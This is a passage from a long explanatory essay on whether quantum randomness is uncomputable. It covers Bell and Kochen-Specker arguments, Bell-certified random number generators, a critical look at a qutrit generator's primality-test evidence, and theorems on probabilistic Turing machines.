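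Landsman states the theorem as a contradiction between four assumptions: that a theory is deterministic; that the Born rule holds; that neither Alice's nor Bob's results depend on the other's setting (locality); and that the settings are statistically independent of each other and of the hidden properties (free choice). At least one of these must be false. The textbook or Copenhagen view rejects determinism and holds that nothing further determines the results.

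Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie began in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952, gives up locality. Its particles always have definite positions, and a wave corresponding to the quantum state guides them. The positions and the measurement setting together determine each result. Randomness enters only through the starting positions, which nobody can know in detail and which are assumed to follow the Born rule. Bohmians disagree about why they follow it. Antony Valentini regards the distribution as an equilibrium that need not always hold, so he is willing to give up the Born rule as a strict law.

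Gerard 't Hooft drops the assumption that experimenters choose their measurement settings freely. In his theory, the universe is fundamentally a cellular automaton, and its state determines both the settings that Alice and Bob choose and the results they obtain. All randomness is then only apparent. This is the clearest existing proposal for a deterministic process that an algorithm could follow.

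The many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett, drops the game's assumption that each measurement has a single result. The quantum state develops into branches without ever jumping to one result, and every possible result occurs in some branch. Wolf (2017), in *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis*, observes that there is no objective randomness in such a universe as long as the state follows the Schrödinger equation. With computable laws and a computable initial state, a program could calculate the whole state. But a single observer's record need not be computable, because endless tosses would produce branches with every sequence of 0s and 1s, and the computable sequences have a total weight of zero under the Born rule. The noisy detector described earlier shows the same contrast between the whole collection of histories and a single one.

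### Landsman's case against determinism

Landsman thinks that Bell's theorem lets Bohm and 't Hooft off too lightly, because it requires a hidden-variable theory to reproduce only the probabilities of single results. He requires the right kind of sequence as well. His argument needs no entangled pairs, just one quantum coin:

1. In a hidden-variable theory, every toss n has a hidden state, h(n).
2. The theory contains a rule g that turns a hidden state into a result, so the nth result is g(h(n)).
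3. Suppose the theory also supplies h. It then specifies the entire outcome sequence. By a second theorem of Chaitin's, a formal theory can derive only finitely many digits of a 1-random sequence, so this outcome sequence is not 1-random. But the Born rule implies that outcome sequences are 1-random with probability 1.
4. Suppose instead that the theory does not supply h. Something else must then pick the hidden states at random with the right probabilities. The theory depends on an outside source of randomness, and Landsman sees no gain over ordinary quantum theory.

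Landsman concludes that no deterministic hidden-variable theory is compatible with quantum theory. As he acknowledges, his notion of determinism is stronger than the usual one, which requires only that a theory's laws and the complete state at one time fix everything that happens later. Newton's mechanics is deterministic in the usual sense, though it doesn't specify where the planets started. A Bohmian can accept step 4 on these grounds and reply that a theory need not specify initial conditions. For example, the hidden state could be an endless string of 0s and 1s, with a law that removes the first digit at each toss and displays it as the result. This law is deterministic in the usual sense, and if the initial string is 1-random, so is the outcome sequence. Landsman's argument shows that the randomness needs a source, and a Bohmian can put it in the initial state.

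Step 3 also has a gap. Chaitin defined a number Ω, the probability that a program halts if coin tosses supply its bits. Its binary digits form a 1-random sequence, even though a formula defines it. A theory could state that the nth result is the nth digit of Ω. That would fix every result, but all except finitely many would be impossible to derive. Landsman admits that he has no exact account of what it means for a theory to provide a sequence, and he mentions Ω as an obstacle to one possible account. If "provide" means "compute", the conclusion follows directly from the definition of computability, without Chaitin's theorem. Landsman finds this version too easy, but it is the one that matters here. Deterministic, computable laws acting on computable initial data can't yield an uncomputable outcome sequence, so anyone who holds that the sequence is uncomputable must give up determinism, computable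 laws or computable initial data.

Experimenters cannot refute a deterministic theory by inspecting results, because they would have to prove that long outcome strings are random, and Chaitin's first theorem rules out such a proof. Landsman compares these theories to zombies for this reason.

Şahin (2021), in *Comments on indeterminism and undecidability*, accepts most of the argument but thinks an unknown algorithm could still produce the results. He says that an unknown algorithm can generate even a 1-random sequence. This is wrong if "algorithm" means a program for a Turing machine, because the definition of 1-randomness covers all programs, including those nobody will ever find. His objection is right, however, in that a sequence may pass every known test and still fail an unknown one.

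His second objection is that if the universe lasts for a finite time, all the quantum coin tosses in its history make up a finite string, which some algorithm can print. A deterministic theory could therefore match everything that quantum theory ever gets right. This is true, but the theory would be a poor one. With overwhelming probability, the shortest program that prints the string is about as long as the string, so the theory's "laws" would just list the results.

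Şahin also points out a limit on his loophole. If each of two distant measuring devices contains a hidden Turing machine, and each particle carries an algorithm, however obscure, for the machine to run, then the results are predetermined in the sense of the game above, and Alice and Bob can't win more than 75 percent of the rounds. Bell's theorem therefore rules out even an algorithm that nobody could know, assuming locality and free choice.

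### How a hidden algorithm would let Alice signal to Bob

Bell's theorem does not rule out a nonlocal algorithm. With such an algorithm, Bob's result may depend on Alice's setting, as in Bohmian mechanics, although in practice nobody can use this dependence to send a message. Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016) prove in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* that if the dependence follows an algorithm, Alice and Bob can use it to send a message.

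In this argument, each measuring device is a box that takes a setting and returns an output. In round n, Alice enters a setting x and Bob a setting y. A computable function B(x, y, n) gives the output of Bob's box, and a similar function gives Alice's. Because the boxes violate a Bell inequality when the settings are chosen by coin toss, at least one box must respond to the distant setting in infinitely many rounds. Suppose it is Bob's. Bob doesn't know B, but he can learn it, and knowing it would let him receive signals from Alice. He would wait for a round in which some choice of y makes his output depend on x, enter that y, and work out from the output what Alice entered.

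The method is learning by enumeration. Alice and Bob assume that some program computes B in at most t(n) steps for each n, where the bound t is known. Bob lists all the programs that run within the bound and adopts the first one that agrees with every output he has seen. When a new output contradicts it, he moves on to the next program that fits. A correct program is on the list, so he switches only finitely many times, though he never knows whether his latest switch was the last.

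There is a difficulty, because Bob can test a program only if he knows Alice's settings, and in a message those are what he is trying to find out. The protocol therefore mixes two kinds of rounds:

1. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a switching sequence S, which assigns a job to every round.
2. In a learning round, S prescribes both settings. Bob compares his output with his current program and replaces the program if necessary.
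3. In a signaling round, S names one bit of Alice's message, and she enters that bit as her setting. Bob checks whether his current program predicts different outputs for x = 0 and x = 1 under some choice of y. If it does, he enters that y and infers the bit from his output.
4. They continue indefinitely. From some round on, Bob's program is correct, and every bit of the message comes up in infinitely many usable rounds.

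If learning and signaling rounds strictly alternated, Bob might settle on a program that is right in every learning round and wrong in every signaling round. Choosing the rounds by coin toss would solve this, but it would introduce randomness, which the argument assumes is absent. Bendersky and colleagues instead use a computable sequence S that looks random to anything as fast as the boxes, meaning that no betting strategy that runs within the time bound t can win unlimited money on its successive entries. If Bob's program kept failing in rounds that S never used for learning, a gambler could compute which rounds those were, bet on signaling each time, and win unlimited money, which contradicts this property. A slower program can generate S, so Alice and Bob need nothing uncomputable.

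If Bob has the message after M rounds of T seconds each, and light takes longer than M × T seconds to travel between them, the message has traveled faster than light. M is finite, but no one can calculate it in advance. If such signaling is impossible, no algorithm of this kind drives the boxes.

The known time bound looks like the weakest assumption, but it is necessary because no single learner can learn every computable function. Bendersky and colleagues defend it with a physical limit on computing speed, 2mc²/πħ steps per second for a system of mass m, or about 5 × 10⁵⁰ for a kilogram. It is unknown whether a mechanism beneath quantum theory would obey a limit derived from quantum theory. The argument doesn't depend on this limit, though, because every program that always halts has some computable time bound. For any given algorithm, the protocol therefore succeeds with some choice of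 t, but Alice and Bob still have to choose it.

Bendersky and colleagues remark that their theorem contradicts none of the standard interpretations, since all of them predict random results. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the measurement itself is random. Bohmian mechanics has deterministic laws, but its initial positions are randomly distributed, so no computable function of x, y and n gives the outputs. The theorem does not rule out 't Hooft's automaton either, because the state that fixes the outputs also fixes the switching sequence and Alice's message, so the outputs need not be independent of them. The theorem excludes the combination of a computable mechanism, free choice, violation of a Bell inequality, and no signaling.

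### Where the settings come from

Free choice is a demanding assumption in practice, because many experimenters have let a computer choose the settings. In their 2014 paper, Bendersky and colleagues use the learning method to show how these experimenters could be deceived. Suppose a dishonest manufacturer, Eve, builds the boxes, and a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random, picks Alice's settings. Between rounds, the boxes share all the settings so far and search for the first program that reproduces them within a time bound Eve selected. If the generator runs within that bound, the boxes eventually predict every new setting. They can then win Bell's game as often as Eve likes with nothing quantum inside.

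This "computability loophole" is no reason to doubt existing experiments, because the search would take an enormous amount of time and the boxes would behave classically until it succeeded. Still, no pseudorandom generator can close the loophole in principle, because Eve could always have allowed for a slower program. Choosing the settings with a quantum device would close it, but the test of quantum non-locality would then rely on quantum randomness from the start.

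Wolf shows that if the settings are incompressible, the results can't be computable. The proof starts with an ideal case in which Alice and Bob win every round, so their result strings x and y differ exactly where their setting strings a and b both have a 1. Quantum theory doesn't allow this, but Wolf extends the proof to correlations that laboratories can produce. Over n rounds, about half of Bob's settings are 1, and in those rounds comparing x with y reveals Alice's setting. Someone who knows b can therefore recover about n/2 incompressible bits from x and y together. Wolf states the no-signaling condition in terms of complexity, as the requirement that Alice's settings don't help to compress Bob's results. It follows that x and y each take at least about n/4 bits to describe, so neither is computable. Wolf also shows, by a more involved argument, that the results remain uncomputable even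 for someone who has the settings.

Wolf concludes that the physical Church-Turing thesis is all or nothing, in that either no device in nature produces uncomputable sequences or a single photon can. The result doesn't settle which is true, because it derives uncomputable results from uncomputable settings, and anyone who believes that everything is computable will deny that anyone has such settings.

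### Random numbers with a Bell certificate

Engineers have built the probabilistic counterpart of Wolf's argument. A Bell-certified generator plays the game many times and uses the success rate to calculate an upper limit on how well an adversary could have guessed the results, whatever is inside the devices. *Extensive search of Shannon entropy-based randomness certification protocols* (2025) describes the usual measure, min-entropy, which is k bits if the adversary's best chance of guessing the results is 2⁻ᵏ.

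*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a public service in Colorado that runs on this principle. Each request triggers 15 million trials, which take about a minute and measure entangled photons at stations some 110 meters apart. If the results contain at least 820 bits of min-entropy, a computer condenses them into 512 nearly uniform bits for publication. Over the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded. The certificate assumes that nothing signals faster than light, the choice of settings is independent of the devices, the clocks and distances are accurate, and the recording equipment is trustworthy.

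Kulikov, Storz and colleagues at ETH Zurich have since weakened the assumption about settings. Their paper *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (2024) allows the sources that choose the settings to be partly predictable, as long as an adversary who knows everything so far can never guess the next bit with a probability above 50.75 percent. The team entangled two superconducting circuits 30 meters apart and ran 1.34 billion trials in about nine hours. The results correspond to winning about 78 percent of the rounds in Bell's game, and the team extracted from them 20,431,465 bits that differ from perfect randomness by at most 10⁻¹². The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Publications* page. Live Science's *Physicists achieve 'perfect randomness' for the first time ever* reported it as the first certified realization of perfect randomness.

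"Perfect" here means unpredictable, which is a property of how the bits arose. Kulikov and colleagues give the example of a printed book of random digits, which may pass every statistical test but are useless as a secret code because anyone can own the book. They add that the process behind an output string cannot be inferred from the string alone. Uncomputability, by contrast, is a property of an infinite sequence, regardless of who knows it or how it arose, so none of the Colorado service's 512-bit outputs can be uncomputable. *Noise robustness of three outcome Bell certified quantum randomness* (2026) finds many Bell tests with three results per side that certify large amounts of randomness despite noise, but it still measures that randomness in bits of min-entropy, as earlier certificates do.

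An endless sequence can also be uncomputable and still partly predictable. The digits of χ with a 0 after each one are uncomputable, but anyone can predict half of them. Certified unpredictability does imply uncomputability, with probability 1, if the generator runs forever and each new block is nearly uniform given all the earlier ones, because the chance of matching any fixed sequence then shrinks toward 0. This is the earlier probability-one argument, but it uses a measured limit on the adversary's guesses instead of relying directly on the Born rule. It still requires settings that are not wholly predetermined. The Zurich experiment tolerates a bias of 0.75 percentage points in each setting bit, but in 't Hooft's universe the settings are completely fixed, so no Bell test could certify anything.

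## The proof of uncomputability from the Kochen-Specker theorem, and its laboratory tests

The Born rule makes an endless sequence of outcomes uncomputable with probability 1, but a computable sequence remains possible in principle. In *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness*, the computer scientist Calude and the physicist Svozil conclude that a quantum coin can never produce a computable sequence, not even an endless run of zeros. Their argument starts from a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967, which restricts the idea that measurements reveal pre-existing values.

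### The Kochen-Specker theorem

Spin is a particle's built-in angular momentum. Measuring a spin-1 particle's spin along any direction gives +1, 0 or −1. For each direction, Kochen and Specker considered the yes-or-no question of whether the spin along it is zero. An experimenter can ask this question about three mutually perpendicular directions at once, and quantum theory predicts exactly one yes and two noes.

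Suppose the particle has a yes-or-no answer for every direction before anyone measures it. Suppose also that the answers are non-contextual, meaning that the answer for one direction doesn't depend on which other two the experimenter measures at the same time. This is a restriction because each direction belongs to infinitely many perpendicular triads, which we can find by rotating the other two directions around it. The answers would then mark every direction yes or no, with exactly one yes in each triad. Kochen and Specker listed 117 directions that can't be marked this way. Later authors needed only 31.

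Unlike Bell's theorem, the Kochen-Specker theorem needs only one particle and no statistics, but it requires measurements with at least three possible results. With only two, each question belongs to a single measurement, so no conflict can arise. Many quantum random number generators measure a photon's polarization, which has two possible results, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The theorem also doesn't identify which directions lack a definite value. Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*, imagine a demon who gives a definite value to every quantity that someone measures and withholds values only from the rest. The theorem is compatible with such a demon, so it can't certify any particular device.

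### Which quantity has no value

Abbott and colleagues therefore proved a stronger theorem that identifies which specific quantities are value indefinite. For a system with three possible results, each quantum state has a corresponding yes-or-no question of whether a measurement finds the system in that state. The overlap of two states is a number from 0 to 1, and its square is the Born-rule probability of finding the system in one state after preparing it in the other. They proved that if a system is prepared in a state a and definite values are non-contextual, the question for a state b has no definite value when the overlap of a and b lies between √(5/14) and 3/√14, or about 0.598 and 0.802.

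The proof represents states by arrows in three dimensions. For any three mutually perpendicular arrows, if one is assigned yes, the other two must be no, and if two are assigned no, the third must be yes.

1. Let a be the arrow (1, 0, 0). The system is in state a, so a has the value yes. Let b be (3, 2, 1), whose overlap with a is 3/√14, and suppose that b also has the value yes.
2. The arrow (0, 1, −1) is perpendicular to a, and (1, −1, −1) is perpendicular to b, so both have the value no. These two form a triad with (2, 1, 1), which must therefore have the value yes.
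3. Steps of this kind lead through 24 triads to the triad (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 0), (1, 1, 2), in which all three arrows have the value no. That is a contradiction, so b cannot have the value yes. A further construction extends this result to every smaller overlap above 0.
4. Now take any b in the stated range and suppose that it has the value no. The arrow perpendicular to both a and b has the value no as well, because a has the value yes. The third arrow of that triad, c, must then have the value yes. If p is the overlap of a and b, the overlap of a and c is √(1 − p²). This is at most 3/√14 when p is at least √(5/14), so step 3 rules out a yes for c.
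5. Since b can have neither value, it is value indefinite.

Kochen and Specker assumed that every quantity has a value and derived a contradiction. This proof assigns a value only where the preparation, the supposed value of b and the triad rules force one, so the contradiction refutes only the assumption that b has a value. *A New Quantum Random Number Generator Certified by Value Indefiniteness* (Agüero Trejo and Calude, 2020) uses a later version that covers every overlap strictly between 0 and 1. In that version, a question has a definite answer only if the Born rule gives one result with certainty.

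To turn the theorem into a random number generator, Abbott and colleagues proposed preparing spin-1 particles with S_z = 0, where S_z is the spin along the z axis, and measuring S_x, the spin along the perpendicular x axis. The result 0 never occurs. The results +1 and −1 each have probability 1/2, because each has an overlap of 1/√2 (about 0.707) with the prepared state. This overlap is well inside the range covered by the 2012 proof. If the axes are misaligned, the overlaps stay within that range as long as the angle between the axes is from 60 to 120 degrees, and +1 and −1 remain equally likely. An experimenter can detect the misalignment by counting how often the result 0 occurs.

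### From missing values to an uncomputable sequence

The derivation combines the theorem with four assumptions:

1. Each run yields one result, so an outcome sequence exists. (The many-worlds interpretation denies this.)
2. By the eigenstate rule, preparing a system in a state gives the question for that state the value yes.
3. Definite values are non-contextual. Together with the eigenstate rule, this means that neither "is the result +1?" nor "is the result −1?" has a definite value in any run.
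4. If some program gives the correct result for every run, each result had a definite value before the measurement. Abbott and colleagues call this the e.p.r. assumption, for "elements of physical reality".

Suppose the outcome sequence is computable. Then, by the EPR assumption, every result had a definite value in advance, which contradicts the value indefiniteness of both questions. The sequence is therefore uncomputable.

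The same reasoning gives a stronger property, bi-immunity. A sequence is bi-immune if no program can compute infinitely many of its values without ever giving a wrong one, even if it may leave the other positions blank. If a program could do this for an outcome sequence, the e.p.r. assumption would imply definite values for the runs it predicts, and the same contradiction would follow. Many uncomputable sequences are not bi-immune. Calude and Svozil give the example of the list of answers to the halting problem, where anyone can get infinitely many entries right by writing programs that obviously halt. The digits of Chaitin's Ω, by contrast, are bi-immune.

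Bi-immunity is weaker than 1-randomness. It doesn't require 0s and 1s to be equally frequent, so a biased device can also produce bi-immune sequences. According to *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability* (Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer, 2021), nobody knows whether any quantum generator produces 1-random sequences with certainty.

A program can still get finitely many results of a bi-immune sequence right. Agüero Trejo and Calude cite a further theorem that, under the same assumptions, no single result is predictable. In their definition, a predictor receives a finite amount of information about the state of the universe, gathered without disturbing the experiment, and outputs 0, 1 or no answer. Over enough repetitions, it must be able to reach any required number of correct answers without a mistake, so a lucky guess about one run does not count as a prediction.

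### A program that matches by luck

The conclusion depends on the e.p.r. assumption, which adapts a criterion from 1935. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen proposed that if we can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing the system, something in physical reality corresponds to that quantity. Abbott and colleagues replace the ability to predict with the existence of a suitable program, even if nobody knows it or could find it. They defend this with an analogy to a gas. No one can list the position and momentum of every particle, but on the classical view those quantities exist and determine what the gas will do.

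The comparison fails when a program matches the outcomes by coincidence. A coin whose tosses are all undetermined could land on 0 forever, although this has probability 0. The program "print 0 forever" would match the run, so the e.p.r. assumption would imply that every toss was predetermined, even though none was. The particles of a gas produce its behavior, whereas this program only happens to match the coin's outcomes.

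Oddly, the assumption also implies that whether the first toss had a value in advance depends on infinitely many later tosses, but not on how the first one landed. This is because changing one result never makes a computable sequence uncomputable, or the reverse.

Abbott, Calude and colleagues later granted, in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2018), that getting from probability 1 to certainty takes a stronger physical assumption. The step depends entirely on this e.p.r. assumption. The Born rule leaves open only cases in which an undetermined process happens to match a program, which the assumption excludes by stipulation.

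The argument is more convincing against a hidden mechanism. If a program really drives the particles, it fixes their results in advance, so no special assumption is needed. The 2012 theorem then rules out every such mechanism with non-contextual values, without using statistics or a second particle.

### Contextual theories and imprecise instruments

A hidden-variable theory can avoid the Kochen-Specker contradiction by being contextual. As Barrett and Kent (2003) explain in *Non-Contextuality, Finite Precision Measurement and the Kochen-Specker Theorem*, this means letting the value of a quantity depend on what else is measured with it. *Remarks on Noncontextual Hidden Variables and Physical Measurements* names Bohm's theory as an existing example. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that keeping non-contextuality and giving up definite values is a choice, and they note that physicists in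 Bell's tradition tend to choose the opposite. In a Bell test, the distance between the two stations is a reason to deny that the setting at one affects the result at the other, but no such reason applies when one instrument measures three quantities on one particle.

Other critics accept non-contextuality and attack the precision that the theorem requires. *Finite precision measurement nullifies the Kochen-Specker theorem* (Meyer, 1999) uses a marking that the mathematicians Chris Godsil and Joseph Zaks had found. It covers only directions (x, y, z) where x, y and z are whole numbers with no common factor and the length √(x² + y² + z²) is also a whole number, such as (1, 2, 2), with length 3. Exactly one of the three numbers is then odd. They can't all be even, because they have no common factor. Odd squares leave remainder 1 on division by 4 and even squares leave 0, so two or three odd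 numbers would give a sum with remainder 2 or 3, which no perfect square has. Two perpendicular directions of this kind can't have their odd numbers in the same place, because xx′ + yy′ + zz′ would then be odd, and it must be 0. Every triad therefore contains exactly one direction with an odd z, and we can mark that one yes. In the triad (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, −2), (2, −2, 1), it is the last.

This doesn't contradict the Kochen-Specker theorem, because the impossible sets include directions that Meyer's set leaves out, such as (2, 1, 1) in the proof above, whose length is √6. But triads of Meyer's kind lie arbitrarily close to every triad, so no experimenter with a real instrument could tell that they had measured (2, 1, 1) instead of a nearby direction that has a value.

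Clifton and Kent (1999), in *Simulating Quantum Mechanics by Non-Contextual Hidden Variables*, constructed models that reproduce the probabilities of quantum theory, which Meyer's marking does not. Like Meyer, they use a set of measurements that comes arbitrarily close to every possible one, but they choose it so that no question belongs to two different triads. They can then assign answers to each triad independently, with the frequencies the Born rule requires. Hidden properties of the instrument determine which exact measurement from the set it performs. *From the problem of Future Contingents to Peres-Mermin square experiments* (2021) concludes that no experimenter could distinguish such a model from quantum theory.

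If nature worked this way, the results of the spin-1 generator could have definite, non-contextual values, and the models would allow those values to form a computable sequence. The generator's tolerance for misalignment does not rule this out, because it only allows the measured state to differ from the intended one. The proof still needs exact perpendicularity among dozens of other arrows, and in these models no instrument can measure all of them. Finite precision, which the popular argument treats as a reason to call nature uncomputable, here leaves open the possibility that outcomes are fixed in advance.

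*A Kochen-Specker Theorem for Imprecisely Specified Measurements* replies that the theorem still applies to slightly imprecise experiments, because a small change in the apparatus changes the probabilities of the results only slightly. But Clifton and Kent's models reproduce those probabilities. Individual values, unlike the probabilities, can change abruptly, because Meyer's marking has yes and no directions arbitrarily close to every direction. An experimenter who aims at one direction therefore learns the value of some unknown neighbor, which does not indicate the value at the target. *Nullification of the Nullification* objects for a similar reason, arguing that a classical measurement must do more than reveal the value of something. Cabello's *Finite-precision measurement does not nullify the Kochen-Specker theorem* also denies that these markings cancel the theorem's physical significance.

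*The Kochen-Specker Theorem for Finite Precision Spin 1-Measurements* goes further by proving that if an instrument's errors are small enough and follow the same pattern whichever way it points, some finite set of directions cannot be assigned even approximate non-contextual values. Keeping the loophole therefore requires assuming that the pattern of errors depends on the direction.

Barrett and Kent answer many of the critics but call the models "ugly and contrived", and the loophole "physically implausible but logically possible". Implausibility is a good reason not to believe the models, but it helps Calude and Svozil less, because they aimed to replace "with probability 1" by "always", and a proof without exceptions has to exclude implausible cases too. *Conway-Kochen and the Finite Precision Loophole* (2014) traces the problem to the theorem's assumption that each of certain mathematical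 operators corresponds to something measurable. Bell's theorem is safer in this respect because, as Clifton and Kent note, experimenters can verify a Bell inequality violation without perfectly precise measurements.

### The qutrit generator and its test

In 2023, Agüero Trejo and colleagues reported the first experimental demonstration that a quantum generator's output is uncomputable. Their device is a qutrit, a quantum system with three possible measurement results. Its three states are the lowest energy levels of a superconducting circuit cooled to about 0.02 degrees above absolute zero. Microwave pulses set up each measurement, and the device completes 312,500 runs per second.

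An earlier qutrit generator had followed the S_z = 0 design. Agüero Trejo and Calude considered its forbidden third result a weakness, because the two remaining results resemble a two-result system, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The new device prepares the state with S_z = +1 and measures S_x, which is the three-result measurement described earlier, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. It needs the later version of the theorem because the two rarer results each have an overlap of 1/2 with the prepared state, below the 2012 range. To get fair bits, the team merged these two results into one symbol.

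They compared ten strings of 2³² bits, about 4.3 billion each, with equally long strings from SHA3, a cryptographic hash function, and from Python's standard random number generator. The comparison uses Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen's test of whether a number n is prime. One picks a candidate between 1 and n − 1 and does a quick calculation with it. If n is prime, every candidate passes. If n is composite, at least half of the candidates fail, and a single failure proves that n is composite. For n = 9, only the candidates 1 and 8 pass.

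Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz connected this method with incompressibility. Suppose we take the candidates from a block of bits instead of picking them at random. Chaitin and Schwartz proved that if the block is long and incompressible enough, its candidates all pass only when n really is prime. A false witness is a block whose candidates all pass although n is composite. Agüero Trejo and colleagues counted the false witnesses in each string for the ten odd composite numbers below 50, moving along the string one bit at a time. Apart from a few for 25, they found them only for 9 and 15. The average counts per string were:

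| Source | False witnesses for 9 | False witnesses for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Qutrit | 536.4 | 131.9 |
| SHA3 | 265.6 | 60.3 |
| Python | 260.1 | 58 |

A standard statistical test comparing the qutrit with each program gave p = 0.0047, just under the team's threshold of 0.005. The two programs did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.978). Agüero Trejo and colleagues concluded that the qutrit has a provable advantage over the best pseudorandom generators.

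### What the false witnesses measure

It is hard to see why more false witnesses should mean better randomness, since the Chaitin-Schwartz theorem implies that sufficiently long and incompressible blocks contain none. Abbott and colleagues called false witnesses violations of the theorem in their 2018 tests, and Kavulich and colleagues treat them as possible signs of a lack of randomness. Agüero Trejo and colleagues instead take them as a sign of better randomness, arguing that chance patterns are bound to appear in long random strings and that a poor generator offers fewer distinct blocks in which to find them.

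They cite an observation by Kavulich and colleagues, who had only 6.4 million bits from their own photon experiment. Kavulich's team cut these into 100 pieces and repeated each more than 26,000 times to fill a long string. The repetitive strings contained no false witnesses. When the team swapped all 0s and 1s, a single piece contained one false witness, and the repetition turned it into 26,214. An unusually low count can therefore expose repetition, but this doesn't make an unusually high count a sign of quality. The right standard is the count that fair, independent bits would produce, which isn't zero because the theorem is about long blocks and the blocks for 9 and 15 have only 40 bits.

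Kavulich and colleagues provide the figures for such a comparison. They tested four programs and a quantum generator at the Australian National University that measures vacuum fluctuations. Averaged over these five sources, the chance that a block was a false witness was 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ for 9 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ for 15, or about 258 and 60 false witnesses in a string of 2³² bits. SHA3 and Python match these values closely, while the qutrit departs from them.

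The arithmetic for 9 suggests why. The test reads a block in base 8, so each digit stands for three bits, and adds 1 to each digit to get a candidate. Only the candidates 1 and 8 pass, so each digit must be 0 or 7, which is 000 or 111 in binary. A false witness for 9 is therefore essentially a row of these triples. Such a row is highly compressible, and it is more common in the output of any source that favors one symbol or tends to repeat itself. With fair bits, a triple has a 1/4 chance of being 000 or 111, so the chance of a dozen in a row is 1/4¹², or 6.0 × 10⁻⁸, the same as the measured rate. If one symbol appeared 57 percent of the time, such a row would be about twice as common.

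Errors in reading the qutrit could cause a bias of roughly this size. The instrument identified the ground state correctly 95 percent of the time, the first excited state 88 percent and the second 78 percent. Ideally, the ground state appears in half the runs and each excited state in a quarter. If every misread excited state were recorded as the ground state, the ground state would be recorded in 0.475 + 0.03 + 0.055 = 56 percent of the runs. With independent bits, that alone would raise the count for 9 by about two-thirds. Agüero Trejo and colleagues say that most readout errors arise because excited states decay to lower ones during the measurement, which biases the results in this direction. The true bias also depends on how often the second excited state is misread as the first, which can't be calculated from the three percentages. If successive runs tended to agree, for instance because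 the qutrit was not fully reset, the count would rise further.

In 2018, Abbott and colleagues checked 80 strings of 2²⁶ bits from the earlier qutrit device for bias by swapping all 0s and 1s. The swap leaves computability and compressibility unchanged, so a difference caused by either should remain after it. They compared the strings with the output of four programs and the digits of π, using four tests based on primality. Two of the tests showed no significant difference. In another, the qutrit strings did better than the computable ones before the swap and worse by the same amount after it, so the cause was bias. In the false-witness test, the qutrit strings differed significantly from three of the five computable sources before the swap and from none after it. Abbott and colleagues judged the evidence inconclusive. Kavulich and colleagues used strings 25 times as long and found no sign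 of a quantum advantage. Agüero Trejo and colleagues report no swapped comparison for the new strings.

The claim to have observed uncomputability in data predates these tests. *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (Calude, Dinneen and Dumitrescu, 2009) compared quantum strings of 2³² bits with the digits of π and the output of mathematical software, and found some statistically significant differences. A follow-up, *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (Calude, Dinneen and colleagues, 2010), presented finite tests of this type as experimental evidence that quantum randomness is uncomputable.

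Agüero Trejo and colleagues concede that no statistical test can decide whether a sequence is uncomputable, but they regard the primality test as a different kind of evidence because it measures how useful the bits are for a task. Their result is a statistical comparison of counts from finite strings, and a program could produce the same counts. For example, a pseudorandom generator adjusted to print 57 percent zeros would find about twice as many false witnesses for 9 as a fair one, and its output would be computable.

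## What randomness adds to a computer, and how a random process is simulated

A machine that only tosses a fair coin and prints the results produces an uncomputable sequence with probability 1, for the same reason that a quantum coin does. But the coin does not help a machine produce a particular uncomputable sequence chosen in advance, such as the digits of χ. These two theorems are compatible. People who say that quantum randomness puts nature beyond computers usually have the first in mind, and those who reply that randomness adds nothing to a computer have the second.

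### Why coin tosses cannot compute a chosen function

A probabilistic Turing machine is an ordinary Turing machine that can also toss a fair coin and enter one of two states depending on the result. Its output can vary from run to run, so we need a convention for what it computes. Ord and Kieu's *Using biased coins as oracles* mentions a lenient one: the machine computes f if, for every input x, it outputs f(x) with probability above 1/2. Under this convention, an ordinary program can replace the machine by following every possible series of tosses in parallel. Whenever a branch halts after k tosses, the program adds 2⁻ᵏ to a running total for that branch's output. When the total for one output passes 1/2, the program prints that output. No other output can also pass 1/2, so the answer is correct.

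In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved that if a probabilistic machine prints a particular infinite sequence with probability above 0, that sequence is computable. Rumyantsev and Shen give a short proof in *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (2013). Suppose the machine prints the sequence s with probability 0.01, and let q(x) be the probability that its output begins with the finite string x.

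1. A program can approximate q(x) from below. It follows all branches for longer and longer and adds up the probabilities of those whose output already begins with x. If q(x) is above some threshold, the program eventually finds this out.
2. For longer and longer initial segments of s, q falls toward 0.01. Some initial segment w therefore has q(w) below 0.012.
3. The digit after w is 0 or 1. The correct continuation has a q of at least 0.01. The two continuations together can't exceed q(w), so the wrong one has less than 0.002.
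4. A program that contains w can improve its estimates for both continuations until one of them passes 0.006. Only the correct one ever will. The program prints that digit and repeats the procedure with the longer string, whose q is still below 0.012.

This program prints s without tossing a coin. The proof doesn't show how to find w, but s is computable as long as such a program exists.

Gerald Sacks proved a more general theorem in 1963, which *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (Brattka, Gherardi and Hölzl, 2013) states alongside the earlier one. If a set of infinite toss sequences has positive probability, and every member of the set is enough to compute s, then s is computable. Here different toss sequences may need different programs, but there are only countably many programs. If each of them succeeded with probability 0, the probability that any of them succeeded would also be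 0. So at least one program succeeds with positive probability, and the 1956 theorem applies to it.

A computer attached to a Geiger counter therefore has zero probability of printing the complete list of answers to the halting problem. In *Infinite Computations with Random Oracles*, Carl and Schlicht (2013) regard Sacks's theorem as the answer to a possible objection to the Church-Turing thesis, that a computer making random choices might compute something a deterministic one can't. They add that the proof depends on a halting computation having read only finitely many random bits. For one type of hypothetical machine that can read infinitely many bits before it halts, the standard axioms of set theory don't settle whether random bits let it compute anything it otherwise couldn't.

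### Tasks with many acceptable answers

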